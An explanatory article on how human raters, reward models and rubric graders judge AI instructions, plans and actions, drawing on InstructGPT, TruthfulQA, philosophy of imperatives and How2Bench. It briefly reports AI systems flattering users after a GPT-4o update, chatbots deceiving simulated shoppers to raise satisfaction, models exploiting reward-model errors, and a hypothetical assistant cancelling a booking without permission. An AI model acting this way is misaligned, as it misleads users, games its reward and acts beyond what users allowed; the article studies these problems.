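# How human feedback and reward models rate AI instructions, plans and actions

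## How ratings become a training signal, and what gets rated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on judgments of their outputs. A rater, which can be a person or a model, judges what the system produces, and training then makes outputs like the better-rated ones more frequent. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goal is hard to specify in advance and notes that it became famous with the release of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers usually train a model on example answers first, and where a program can check the result, as with a maths answer or code with tests, they can reward the model for passing the check.

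Many of the outputs that raters judge are statements, which they can assess for truth. But assistants also give instructions, propose plans, and act for their users by calling other software. For these outputs, a rater may need to consider whether the instruction, plan or action would work, whether the user had permitted it, or whether something better was available.

### From judgments to a score

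The recipe that Lambert calls canonical comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a model that continued text but followed requests poorly. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and trained the model to imitate those answers. Then they sampled between four and nine outputs for each of a larger set of prompts, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

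People work too slowly to judge every output that training generates, so Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to fit a reward model, a model trained on ratings to score any output. In the last step, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

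The bridge from comparisons to scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives output A the score r_A and output B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, which means a rater should choose A about 73 times in 100. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.95 when A scores 3 higher. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the formula to short clips of an agent's behaviour and compared it with chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

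Fitting uses the formula in reverse, searching for scores that make the raters' known choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The larger penalty moves the scores more strongly, towards ranking B above A.

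The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A comparison therefore does not show whether either output was acceptable, since the rater may have picked the less bad of two failures. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, and they chose it so that the contractors' own written answers scored zero on average. Raters also cannot always decide between two outputs. In the 2017 work, they could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the researchers left the pair out. When raters find a kind of behaviour hard to judge, then, the reward model gets little evidence about it but still produces a score.

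InstructGPT's reward models predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have, but still got more than a quarter of comparisons wrong. Their accuracy was 72.4% for contractors whose ratings they had trained on and 69.6% for contractors whose ratings were not used in training. In a separate test, contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Lambert calls such a reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective, and a language model trained hard to maximize a proxy can exploit its errors. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grew as the language model moved away from its starting point.

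### Grading against a rubric

Developers don't have to fit a reward model to human ratings. They can instead give a capable language model a rubric, a list of separate requirements to check an output against, and use the model's grades directly as the reward.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, a large model used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. In one version, GPT-4o-mini marked each item separately as met or not met, and the reward was the weight of the items met divided by the weight of all items. For example, if a rubric has an essential item (weight 1.0), an important one (0.7) and an optional one (0.3), an answer that meets only the essential and optional items earns 1.3 / 2.0, or 0.65.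 Gunjal and colleagues point out that checking a maths answer automatically is a special case of this method, in which the rubric has a single item.

Human judgment is still part of the process, but it now enters through the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model scored 32.0% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, when its training rubrics were written without reference answers, and 35.9% when they were written with them. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) observes that rubric methods often depend on reference answers, or on human preference data to train the model that writes the rubrics. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists common faults in rubrics, including gaps in coverage, items that combine two qualities, items that favour the worse answer, and near-duplicates that count one quality twice.

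The method is cheap enough for small experiments. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a run on 402 prompts, with about seven yes/no requirements each, where grading cost about $12. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined. One run of this size is weak evidence, but it suggests that more training on a grade does not always raise even that grade.

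### The choices behind a rating

People who collect ratings must decide what the rater looks at, what question the rater answers, what form the answer takes, and whether the rater answers before or after the results are known. Published studies often vary several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused an effect.

People most often confuse the criterion with the rating format. The criterion is the question a rater is asked about an output, such as "is it true?" or "would it work?" The rating format is the form of the answer, which can be yes or no, a label, a grade, a comparison or a written comment. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between the format of feedback and its objective. Almost any criterion can go with almost any format. A rater can answer "would it work?" with a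 yes, a 7 out of 10, a choice between two outputs, or a paragraph explaining where the output would fail.

A grading model can answer "True" or "False" without judging whether the output is true. In the rubric method that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the grading model answers True or False for each item, and the output earns the item's weight if the answer is True. That answer means only that the output meets the requirement, so a poem can get a True for rhyming. Using this format does not commit anyone to the view that the output can itself be true, and whether instructions can be true is a separate question.

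One experiment by Gunjal and colleagues comes close to changing only the criterion and not the rating format. A grading model gave each answer a single grade from 1 to 10, either with or without seeing a rubric for that question. The model trained on grades given without the rubric scored 23.9% on HealthBench, and the one trained on grades given with it scored 35.9%. The gap is large, but it should be discounted somewhat because HealthBench itself scores answers against physician-written rubrics, and training on rubrics prepares a model for that kind of test.

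InstructGPT's contractors evaluated outputs by grading overall quality from 1 to 7 and answering eleven yes/no questions, such as whether the output broke a constraint in the request or gave harmful advice. The same contractors put helpfulness to the user first when judging text for the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the same kind of text in the final evaluations.

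A rating format may also leave the criterion open. A thumbs-up button records one bit, and the user decides what to judge. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, covering whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o using an additional signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards pleasing users because it can favour agreeable answers.

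Rating formats differ in how much of a rater's judgment they preserve. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes a five-point comparison scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. According to Lambert, almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting the reward model. This reduction makes "much better" and "slightly better" count the same.

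*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback on a single step, a segment, a whole episode and an agent's overall behaviour. In the paper's example, the owner of a household robot might judge where it put one object or how it cleaned the entire room. A trajectory is the record of an agent's actions and observations during a task, or a segment of that record. A rater who compares two trajectories may be judging the outcomes or how sensibly the agent acted. The paper also separates feedback on behaviour the rater has observed from feedback on hypothetical behaviour. A written plan doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the rater observes the text but has to imagine the behaviour.

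The timing of a rating also affects what it rewards. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors also marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but Ouyang and colleagues dropped this criterion because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how such guesswork can affect training. They trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers, with another language model as the rater. When the rater judged the conversation as soon as it ended, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases to the shoppers fell below zero. One chatbot, for example, claimed that televisions had a resolution they lacked. When the rater first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and real value rose together. Although the shoppers were simulated, the results illustrate how a rating given at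 the end of a conversation rewards advice that sounds good.

### Two bookings for one flight

Suppose a user has two bookings for the same flight, an earlier one (A) and a later one (B), and wants one of them cancelled. One of the two is refundable, and the user has not said which to cancel. An assistant could respond with an assertion, which states how things are and so can be true or false. It could give an instruction, which tells or advises someone to do something. It could offer a plan, which is a proposed sequence of actions for reaching a goal, not yet carried out. Or it could take an action, which is something the AI system does itself.

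| Output | In the booking case | A question for the rater | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "You have two bookings." | Is it true? | The airline's records |
| Instruction | "Cancel the later one on the airline's site." | Would following it get the user what they want? | What the site allows, which booking is refundable, what the user cares about |
| Plan | Check the fare rules, cancel the refundable booking, confirm the refund | Would these steps, in this order, reach the goal, and is there a better way? | How each step depends on the one before |
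| Action | The call that cancels booking B | Was it the right thing to do at that point, and had the user permitted it? | What the assistant had seen and what the user had asked for |

The airline's records show whether the assertion is true, whatever the user wants, but they are not enough to judge the instruction. If booking A is the refundable one, a user who cancels the later booking loses money, even though everything the assistant stated about the bookings was correct. A true-false rating may not fit the instruction, because it is not obvious what in the records would make "cancel the later one" true.

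A rater can approve the plan without knowing which booking is refundable, because the plan's first step is to find out. Without that knowledge, the rater could not responsibly approve the instruction, which already names a booking. But a plan, unlike a single instruction, can fail because its steps are in the wrong order, even if each step is sensible. For example, the assistant might cancel a booking before reading the fare rules.

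Someone who reads a bad instruction may notice the problem and ignore it, but an action takes effect when the assistant makes the call. A rater can check afterwards whether booking B was cancelled and whether the refund arrived, but neither fact shows that the user had agreed to cancel booking B in particular. An assistant that picked a booking at random would choose the right one about half the time. Until the rater knows whether the refund arrived, they can only judge whether the call was sensible given what the assistant had seen.

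Real replies mix these outputs. An assistant might write that there are two bookings, that it has cancelled B, and that the user should watch for the refund. A contractor who gives the whole reply 5 out of 7 has not answered the table's questions separately, and a reward model fitted to such grades cannot recover which part of the reply led to the 5.

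## Whether instructions and plans can be rated true or false

It is still unclear what, if anything, would make "Cancel the later one" true. How much that matters depends on what a truth rating measures.

### What a truth rating measures

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an unusually explicit definition of truth. A claim counts as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so "Libras have friendly personalities" counts as false even though astrologers may believe it. The benchmark has 817 questions that can lead people, and models trained on people's writing, to repeat misconceptions. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, which can represent the probability that the answer is true.

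An answer is truthful under this definition if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore scores 1, and a model that always gave that answer would be perfectly truthful. So a truth rating is incomplete even for assertions. Lin and colleagues deal with this by rating informativeness separately, and the two ratings can differ a lot. Their best model, a version of GPT-3 prompted to say "I have no comment" unless the answer was certain, answered truthfully 58% of the time, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

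Lin and colleagues rated the answers themselves, giving each answer one of 13 labels with scores fixed beforehand ("mostly true" scores 0.9, for example). Two of the labels, which both score 0.5, cover answers that don't fit a scale of truth. "No truth value" covers replies such as "No" to the question of why veins appear blue, and "subjective" is applied to the advice that you should display the US flag properly if you fly it at night. The main results count every score of 0.5 or more as truthful, so they group this advice with established facts. An answer that contradicts itself scores 0.49 and therefore doesn't count as truthful.

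This fits the definition, since an answer with no claims can't contain a false one. But it would make a poor reward for instructions, because bad advice would pass as easily as good advice if it contained no false claims.

In one published example, however, raters marked an imperative as false. The question asked for great investments with no risk at all, and GPT-3 answered, "Buy gold and silver, and invest in cryptocurrencies." Presumably the raters read the answer together with the question, as a claim that these investments are great and carry no risk. If the question had been what to do with a spare thousand dollars, the same answer would not have implied this.

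Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose truthfulness standards for AI systems in general. They define a truthful system by a condition on its statements:

for every S: if the system states S, then S is true

An output that makes no claims meets this condition automatically. In the method of Evans and colleagues, evaluators first identify the claims in a text, then judge whether each one is true. If a sentence is ambiguous, they score each reading and give more weight to those a listener is more likely to adopt. The standard also covers some outputs that aren't plain descriptions, such as promises. If a system breaks a promise, Evans and colleagues would probably count the promise as a negligent falsehood, unless something unexpected prevented the system from keeping it. Fiction can meet the standard if the system first says that it is going to tell a story.

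An evaluator applying this method to an instruction would find and check the claims in it. This is useful, but it does not settle how to judge the part that tells someone what to do.

Evans and colleagues also had a practical reason for choosing truth over harm as the standard. An evaluator needs only the statement and the facts to check whether a statement is true, but has to trace its effects well beyond the conversation to find out whether it did damage. This advantage tends to disappear with instructions, because what matters about an instruction is mostly what happens when someone follows it.

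### Why an instruction may have no truth value

Most philosophers who have written on the question think that instructions can't be true or false. Vranas (2008) argues in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic I* that it makes no sense to call "kiss me" true, and lists David Lewis among the critics of this view.

An output's grammar doesn't reliably show whether the view covers it. "I command you to wipe my nose" has the form of a description but gives a command. "Marry in haste and repent at leisure" has the form of an instruction, but people use it to claim that those who marry hastily regret it later, which can be false. A rater who wants to separate assertions from instructions therefore has to consider what the assistant was using the sentence to do.

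The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described the resulting problem in 1938. Logicians usually say that a conclusion follows from some premises if it must be true whenever they are. If instructions can't be true, it seems nothing can follow from them. Yet "cancel booking B" does seem to follow from "cancel booking B and confirm the refund", and "keep booking B" seems to conflict with both. So either logic covers things that are neither true nor false, or these apparent relations between instructions aren't logical ones. Philosophers call this Jørgensen's dilemma. It matters to anyone who rates plans, because a rater needs to be able to say that step 4 contradicts step 2, whether or not steps can be true or false.

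One way out is to find something that can do for instructions what truth does for assertions. Vranas discusses two candidates.

An instruction can be rated by whether it is satisfied. "Kiss me" is satisfied if you kiss me and violated if you don't. A conditional instruction needs a third value. Vranas's example is "If you love me, kiss me", which is satisfied if you love me and kiss me, violated if you love me and don't kiss me, and avoided if you don't love me, whether you kiss me or not. The ordinary logic of assertions has no third value, and its standard conditional, "if P then Q", counts as true whenever P is false.

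The third value, "avoided", changes the measured compliance rate. Suppose 100 users receive the instruction "If the fare is refundable, cancel booking B." The fare is refundable for 40 of them, and 30 of those 40 cancel. The instruction is then satisfied 30 times, violated 10 times and avoided 60 times. Among the users it applied to, 75% followed it. If raters could choose only "satisfied" or "violated", the rate would be 90% with the avoided cases counted as satisfied and 30% with them counted as violated.

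An instruction is satisfied when the listener carries it out, so even a harmful one, such as "Send your password to this address", is satisfied whenever someone complies. A system trained to maximize satisfaction would learn to give instructions that people readily follow, such as easy ones or ones they already meant to carry out.

Vranas's other candidate is bindingness, which comes closer to evaluating the instruction itself. In his paper, an instruction is binding if the person it addresses has a reason to follow it. This requirement is too weak for rating advice, because people have some reason to do almost anything. For example, saving money is a reason to cancel the flight to your own wedding. From here on, "binding" means that the person has an undefeated reason to follow the instruction, one that no stronger consideration outweighs. Binding instructions in this sense include ordinary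 good advice that nobody is obliged to take.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022), in *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view from the study of how people use language. They sort utterances by what the speaker does with them. They call assertions "assertives" and instructions "directives", as when a medical app tells a user, "Seek out therapy immediately." Other utterances express a feeling, make a promise or, like a declaration of war, change the facts because someone with authority says the words. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel judge only assertives by whether they are true, and they doubt that any single standard will suit everything a conversational system says.

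Three criteria have been proposed for judging directives. A directive should rest on an accurate understanding of how means lead to ends, and it should fit the listener's wants or needs. Its goal should also be one the listener has reason to pursue, which is what makes the directive valuable or correct.

The same sentence can meet one criterion and fail another. A user with a duplicate booking has good reason to want the money back, so "cancel booking B" may have a good goal, but it is the wrong means if B is the booking that can't be refunded. Raters can also choose whether to go by wants or needs, since the phrase "wants or needs" allows either. A user may want the cheaper flight but need the one that arrives before a funeral, and a rater who goes by wants will prefer different advice from one who goes by needs.

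Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between a correct directive and a successful one, which persuades the listener to act. The medical app's message succeeds if a healthy user books six months of unnecessary therapy, and fails if a user who badly needs therapy ignores the message. The distinction matters for collecting ratings because users who have just received advice can readily report whether it persuaded them, but often can't judge whether it was correct. In Liang and colleagues' study, for example, chatbots satisfied simulated shoppers while leaving them worse off.

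### Turning an instruction into an assertion

None of this rules out true-false ratings, because a rater doesn't have to judge an instruction in the form the assistant gave it. The rater can translate it into an assertion about what following it would do:

Following these steps will achieve G under conditions C.

Here G is a goal, such as getting the money back, and C lists the circumstances, such as a refundable fare. The assertion can be true or false. If the outcome is uncertain, the rater can estimate a probability instead:

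P(G | the user follows the steps, and C holds)

This is the same kind of number as a TruthfulQA score. It also works for plans, with the steps in a fixed order. If planning programs have a complete formal description of what each action does, they can verify such claims exactly.

The translation is a serious reply to the case against true-false ratings. It captures the means-and-ends part of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account. It also gives raters a definite claim to check, because they can use the airline's fare rules to help judge whether cancelling B will bring a refund.

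A description of what a person wants can lose the part that directs someone to act. Vranas illustrates this with a completely paralysed patient whose robot nurse reads brain waves but can translate them only into declarative sentences. The patient thinks, "I want you to wipe my nose." The robot replies that it understands the patient has this desire, and does nothing. Vranas grants that "I command you to wipe my nose" might work better. The loss matters to the patient, but it need not be a problem for a rater, who only has to judge the instruction.

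G causes more serious problems, because an instruction usually doesn't state its goal and the rater has to supply one. Suppose the assistant says "Cancel the later one", and the later booking, B, is the one that can't be refunded. The translation is true if G is "hold only one booking" and false if G is "get the money back". It is also true if G is "arrive as early as possible", provided the earlier flight also lands first. The same instruction therefore gives three assertions, which don't all have the same truth value.

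The weighting method that Evans and colleagues suggest for ambiguous statements doesn't fully solve this. If 70% of listeners would take the instruction to be about the refund and 30% would take it to be about having a single booking, the score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.3. But the chance of a refund is zero and the chance of ending up with a single booking is close to one, so the 0.3 mostly reflects how listeners guess at an unstated goal.

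Some translations are true because they are tautologies. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel imagine a user who feels bad about the political situation in the Middle East and asks what to do. The system suggests doing whatever makes the user feel better. Translated, this becomes "Doing whatever makes you feel better will make you feel better". Lin and colleagues give tautologies full marks for truth and zero for informativeness, which seems right here. Read literally, the advice also covers bullying colleagues if that helps, but this doesn't lower its truth rating.

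Adding conditions can likewise make an assertion uninformative. "Cancelling B will get the money back if the fare is refundable, the deadline hasn't passed and the airline processes the request" is much less likely to be false than "Cancelling B will get the money back". With enough conditions, the assertion can hardly be false, but the user has to check them all. Evans and colleagues consider a similar worry, that readers might come to ignore caveats on ordinary statements as they ignore terms of service. They expect users to favour systems that avoid excessive caveats. Users would have to provide that pressure, because a truth rating alone rewards every added condition that makes the claim less likely to be false.

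Even with a clear goal and reasonable conditions, the translation leaves out things that a user cares about:

- **Side effects.** Cancelling B may bring a refund and also cancel a return flight on the same ticket. The assertion about the refund is still true.
- **Better alternatives.** Suppose there is a 60% chance that B is the refundable booking, and a five-minute call to the airline would settle the question. "Cancelling B will get the money back" is more likely true than false, and it would pass a threshold of 0.5. "Call the airline first" is still much better advice.
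- **Permission.** If the user's employer paid for B, the user may have no right to cancel it. The refund would arrive all the same.

The 60% example also shows that a probability of success isn't enough to settle whether advice is good. A 60% chance might be fine for a recipe, where failure wastes some flour, but unacceptable for a dose of medicine. The rater also needs to know how bad failure would be.

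Evans and colleagues recommend splitting a long text into separate claims and evaluating each one in context. A rater who judges a plan this way may approve every step and still overlook a large chance that the plan fails. For example, if a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The plan therefore needs a rating of its own.

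Someone who favours true-false ratings can answer most of these objections by adding assertions for the rater to judge. The rater would judge whether the steps achieve G, whether the user has reason to pursue G, whether the steps have side effects the user would object to, whether some available alternative would serve the user better, and whether everyone whose permission matters has given it. Evans and colleagues propose that users draw out such assertions by asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would significantly change their mind. A user could also ask, "Is there a better option that you haven't mentioned?" The assistant's reply would be an assertion that could be false.

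This reply largely works, but some of the added assertions are contentious. Philosophers disagree about whether claims such as "you have reason to pursue this goal" can be true or false, and Lin and colleagues labelled a "should" statement subjective. Someone who accepts that all the added assertions are true or false must then rate at least five assertions instead of one instruction, and these require different evidence. A rater can check the airline's rules to see whether a refund is due, but only the user, or someone who knows the user well, can say which flight matters more. A single "true" or "false" for the whole instruction would hide which of the five assertions was false, just as a single grade for a mixed reply hides which part was wrong.

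So raters can still answer yes or no to each question separately, but "is it true?" does not work as a single criterion for the instruction as a whole.

### Assertions inside instructions

Truth ratings are still useful for checking the facts that most instructions take for granted. "Cancel the later one on the airline's site" assumes that there are at least two bookings, that one is later and that the site allows cancellations. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe presupposing something as taking its truth for granted and assuming that others in the conversation do too. This makes a false presupposition easy to miss. Telling the user to cancel on the site doesn't invite them to check whether it allows cancellations, as stating that it does would.

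Raters can list these assumptions and mark each as true or false. That would catch an assistant that invents a button, a form or a booking, but not an assistant that names the wrong one of two real bookings. Raters can check for both kinds of error at once by asking whether the steps contain a critical failure, meaning a flaw that would stop the user from reaching the goal or make the steps unusable.

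### One instruction, four ratings

The differences are easiest to see when the instruction stays the same and the circumstances change. In the cases below, the instruction is "If the fare is refundable, cancel booking B", and the goal is to get back the money for B. If Vranas is right, the instruction has no truth value in any of these cases, so the true-false column shows the rating of a translation: "If the fare is refundable, cancelling B will get the money back."

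| What happens | Translation true or false? | Satisfied? | Binding? | Goal achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fare is refundable. The user cancels B and receives the money. | True | Satisfied | Yes | Yes |
| The fare is refundable. The user forgets and keeps both bookings. | True, but untested | Violated | Yes | No |
| The fare isn't refundable. The user keeps both bookings. | True, but untested | Avoided | Nothing to follow | No |
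| The fare is refundable. The user cancels B and receives the money, but only B would have reached an important meeting on time. | True | Satisfied | No | Yes |
| The fare is refundable, but the refund deadline has passed. The user cancels B. | False | Satisfied | No | No |

The case where the user misses the meeting is the clearest problem for a truth rating. Cancelling B was a mistake even though the translation was true, the user followed the instruction and the money arrived. Only the binding column records that mistake. A rater could avoid the problem by including the meeting in the goal, but only if they knew about it.

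The case of the forgetful user shows the opposite error. The advice was good but achieved nothing because the user didn't act on it. If a developer trained the assistant on results alone, this conversation would count against the assistant.

When the fare isn't refundable, the instruction is avoided whatever the user does, so a user who cancels anyway loses the money without violating it. The instruction also omits what to do instead, which a user with two bookings would probably want to know. A plan could add a second branch, such as "otherwise, check whether A is refundable." None of the four ratings covers whether the advice was complete, so a rater who cares about that needs another question.

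The "no" under "binding" for the missed deadline rests on the assumption that a person's reasons depend on the facts. If they depend instead on what the person could have known, and the airline had hidden the deadline in its small print, the user did have undefeated reason to cancel. Two careful raters could therefore agree on everything that happened and still disagree about this case.

### What a rater's verdict is evidence of

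When raters disagree, a developer has to decide whether some of them have made a mistake. That depends on why the developer wanted their judgments. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely state this reason, and distinguishes three roles that an annotator, or human rater, can play.

In the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Coyne counts InstructGPT as an example, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them.

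In the evidence model, raters tell the designers something the designers didn't already know. The evidence can concern a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or what a community believes or prefers, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne's example is the 2022 work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

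In the authority model, raters have some right to decide how the system should behave, much as a legislature has a right to make laws. Their judgments count because of who the raters are, whether or not those judgments report any fact. Coyne thinks a single rater doesn't gain this right just by doing the job. A group might have it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be guided by it.

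Suppose ten raters judge the instruction "Cancel booking B" and six approve. If the question was whether the airline will pay a refund, there is one right answer and at least four raters have it wrong. A majority vote is then a reasonable guess, and raters who know about fares deserve more weight. If the question was what travellers in general would prefer, 60% may be the correct answer, and reducing it to "yes" loses information. If the raters were standing in for the designers, the designers can settle the case. If the raters had authority, the vote may be the decision, although Coyne notes that the fairness of majority rule needs a separate argument.

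Agreement between raters is a sensible test of the ratings when all the raters are trying to find the same fact or match the same designers, but a poor one when they represent a population that disagrees. If a developer recruits a representative group and then removes the people who disagree with the designers, the group is no longer representative.

Vague questions add to the problem. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that raters could take this to mean applying company policy, community standards or their own judgment. He suggests that such confusion may partly explain why agreement between raters is often low. This is plausible, but he bases it on a close reading of published papers, and he calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters. Asking raters "Is this a good instruction?" would invite the same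 confusion.

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the raters, the wording, the checks and the method of combining answers for each one. He notes that even helpfulness breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and he cites research in which ratings of separate aspects worked better than overall ratings. For the booking advice, the split might look like this:

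| Question | What the answer is evidence of | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Will cancelling B bring a refund? | A fact about the airline | Someone who knows the fare rules |
| Would most travellers mind losing the later flight? | What a population prefers | A representative sample of travellers |
| Should the assistant give one recommendation or set out the options? | The designers' view of their product | Raters who know the designers' guidelines |
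| Does this user want the refund more than the later flight? | What this user wants | The user, or a rater who has the user's messages |
| Has the user agreed to cancel B? | What this user has allowed | The user, or a rater who has the user's messages |

The last two questions fit Coyne's scheme less neatly than the others. He discusses authority mainly as something raters might hold on behalf of the public, over how a system behaves in general. Here the authority belongs to one user, who is usually not the rater. Even a representative sample of travellers cannot authorize the cancellation of someone else's flight. A rater who marks the cancellation as permitted is giving evidence about whether the user agreed, and can be wrong.

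Coyne acknowledges that separate ratings cost more to collect and train on. Developers also have to combine them at some point, because training usually needs a single reward. Coyne replies that every reward already weights different values, whether or not anyone chose the weights, and that developers can ask whether designers, evidence or representatives of the public should set the weights too.

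For instructions and plans, the method of combining the ratings can matter as much as the ratings. A rubric might have four equally weighted items: the steps would work, the goal suits the user, no better option is available and the user has given permission. Under the weighted scoring that Gunjal and colleagues used, a plan that meets every item except permission scores 0.75, while a plan that would work and has permission but fails the other two items scores 0.5. Training on these scores would favour the plan that the user never agreed to. A developer who considers that unacceptable could give no reward to plans that lack permission.

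## Rating written instructions by whether they would fail

A rater can judge an instruction by how well it serves the person who needs it, rather than by whether it is true. *TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to requests for advice that people had posted about their problems on Reddit, a discussion site. In one, a high-school student had panicked during a dissection, and her teacher had refused to set another assignment. Many replies could help her, so there was no single correct answer to compare a model's reply with.

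### Advice judged by how much it helps

For each round of the test, Zellers and colleagues collected 200 popular situations from the previous two weeks. Paid workers read each one with a model's advice and the human advice that Reddit users had voted highest, without knowing which was which. They chose the more helpful reply, then marked the other as slightly helpful, not helpful or dangerous. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. A model whose advice was as helpful as the top human reply would win about half the time.

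The best model, a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters and extra training on 600,000 pieces of Reddit advice, won 14.5% of comparisons, while the second-highest human reply won 41%. GPT-3 won 4.0%, no more than a simple program that found the most similar old post and copied its top reply. T5's advice to the student seemed to assume that she was asking the teacher to do the project.

The test measured whether advice looked helpful to a careful stranger, because the workers didn't have the problems themselves and nobody followed the advice. Zellers and colleagues had considered posting the models' replies on Reddit and letting users vote, but decided against it because someone might act on harmful advice, believing that other people had endorsed it.

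Models have clearly improved since 2020, but it is hard to say by how much because later tests measure something different. GPT-5 wrote steps with no serious flaw for 68% of everyday goals in one test from 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 92% in another. The typical faults have also changed. In 2020 models often confused the people in a story, while recent models are more likely to leave out a required step or a cooking time.

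### From a web page to a verdict

Zellers and colleagues needed human workers for every judgment, which cost roughly $400 per model. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) looked for a question that a language model could answer reliably about thousands of sets of instructions. In *How2Everything*, they chose to ask whether the steps contain a critical failure.

Chang and colleagues began with 980,000 web pages, mostly tutorials, and used GPT-4.1 to extract 351,000 procedures, each with a goal, a list of resources and a set of reference steps. GPT-4.1 also made the goals more specific, so that fewer methods would satisfy them. They dropped procedures that involve clicking through a website or an app, because a rater can't check those without seeing the screen. They kept 7,000 procedures as a test, How2Bench, and used others for training.

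A model taking the test sees the goal, the resources and the number of steps required, and writes that many one-sentence steps. The rater, which is another language model, sees all of this and the reference steps. It looks for critical failures, which Chang and colleagues define as departures from the reference serious enough to prevent the goal from being reached or to make the steps unusable. These include omissions, extra actions, contradictions and severe vagueness. The rater lists every critical failure it finds and the steps involved. If the list is empty, the procedure passes. The score, called How2Score, is the share that pass:

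How2Score = procedures with no critical failure / all procedures

In one example, the goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment by following the legal procedure for notifying the co-owners and transferring ownership. The resources are a notary, a notarial document, a letter with a list of contents, and a receipt.

| | Reference steps | Steps written by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a notice to the co-owners with the conditions of sale | Have a notary draft a notice to the co-owners |
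| 2 | Have a notary draw up a document with those conditions | Send the notice and keep the postal receipt |
| 3 | Send the document to each co-owner and get receipts | Have the notary prepare the final sale agreement |
| 4 | Wait 30 days for co-owners to say whether they want to buy | Sign the agreement in front of the notary |
| 5 | Sell the share to someone else | Collect the registered document and the receipt |

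Gemini's steps fail because they omit the 30-day wait, during which the co-owners can decide to buy the share themselves. Each step is reasonable on its own, so a rater who checked them one at a time might have found nothing wrong. The steps from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both passed. In Claude's, the notary prepares the sale "after the statutory waiting period expires", which the rater accepted even though the number of days is missing.

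### How well raters agree

Annotators found the criterion difficult in early trials. Some called any difference from the reference critical, while others missed obvious failures because the steps read smoothly. Chang and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.273, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

They then rewrote the training materials, added examples of acceptable differences, and chose the three annotators who had understood the task best. These three judged 200 procedures with an alpha of 0.593. Each annotator's agreement with the other two was between 84.7% and 88.5%. This is respectable for procedures that nobody carried out, but the annotators were selected for applying the definition well, so ordinary users might disagree more about what counts as critical.

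Chang and colleagues adapted the criterion from step labels in mathematics, where raters look for the first wrong step in a solution. When they required their annotators to agree on where the first failure occurred, alpha fell to 0.307. For example, it isn't obvious whether the apartment sale first goes wrong at step 3, where the notary prepares the sale agreement too early, or at step 4, where the seller signs it. A single verdict on the whole procedure avoids this problem, but as a reward it gives the model less information about what to fix.

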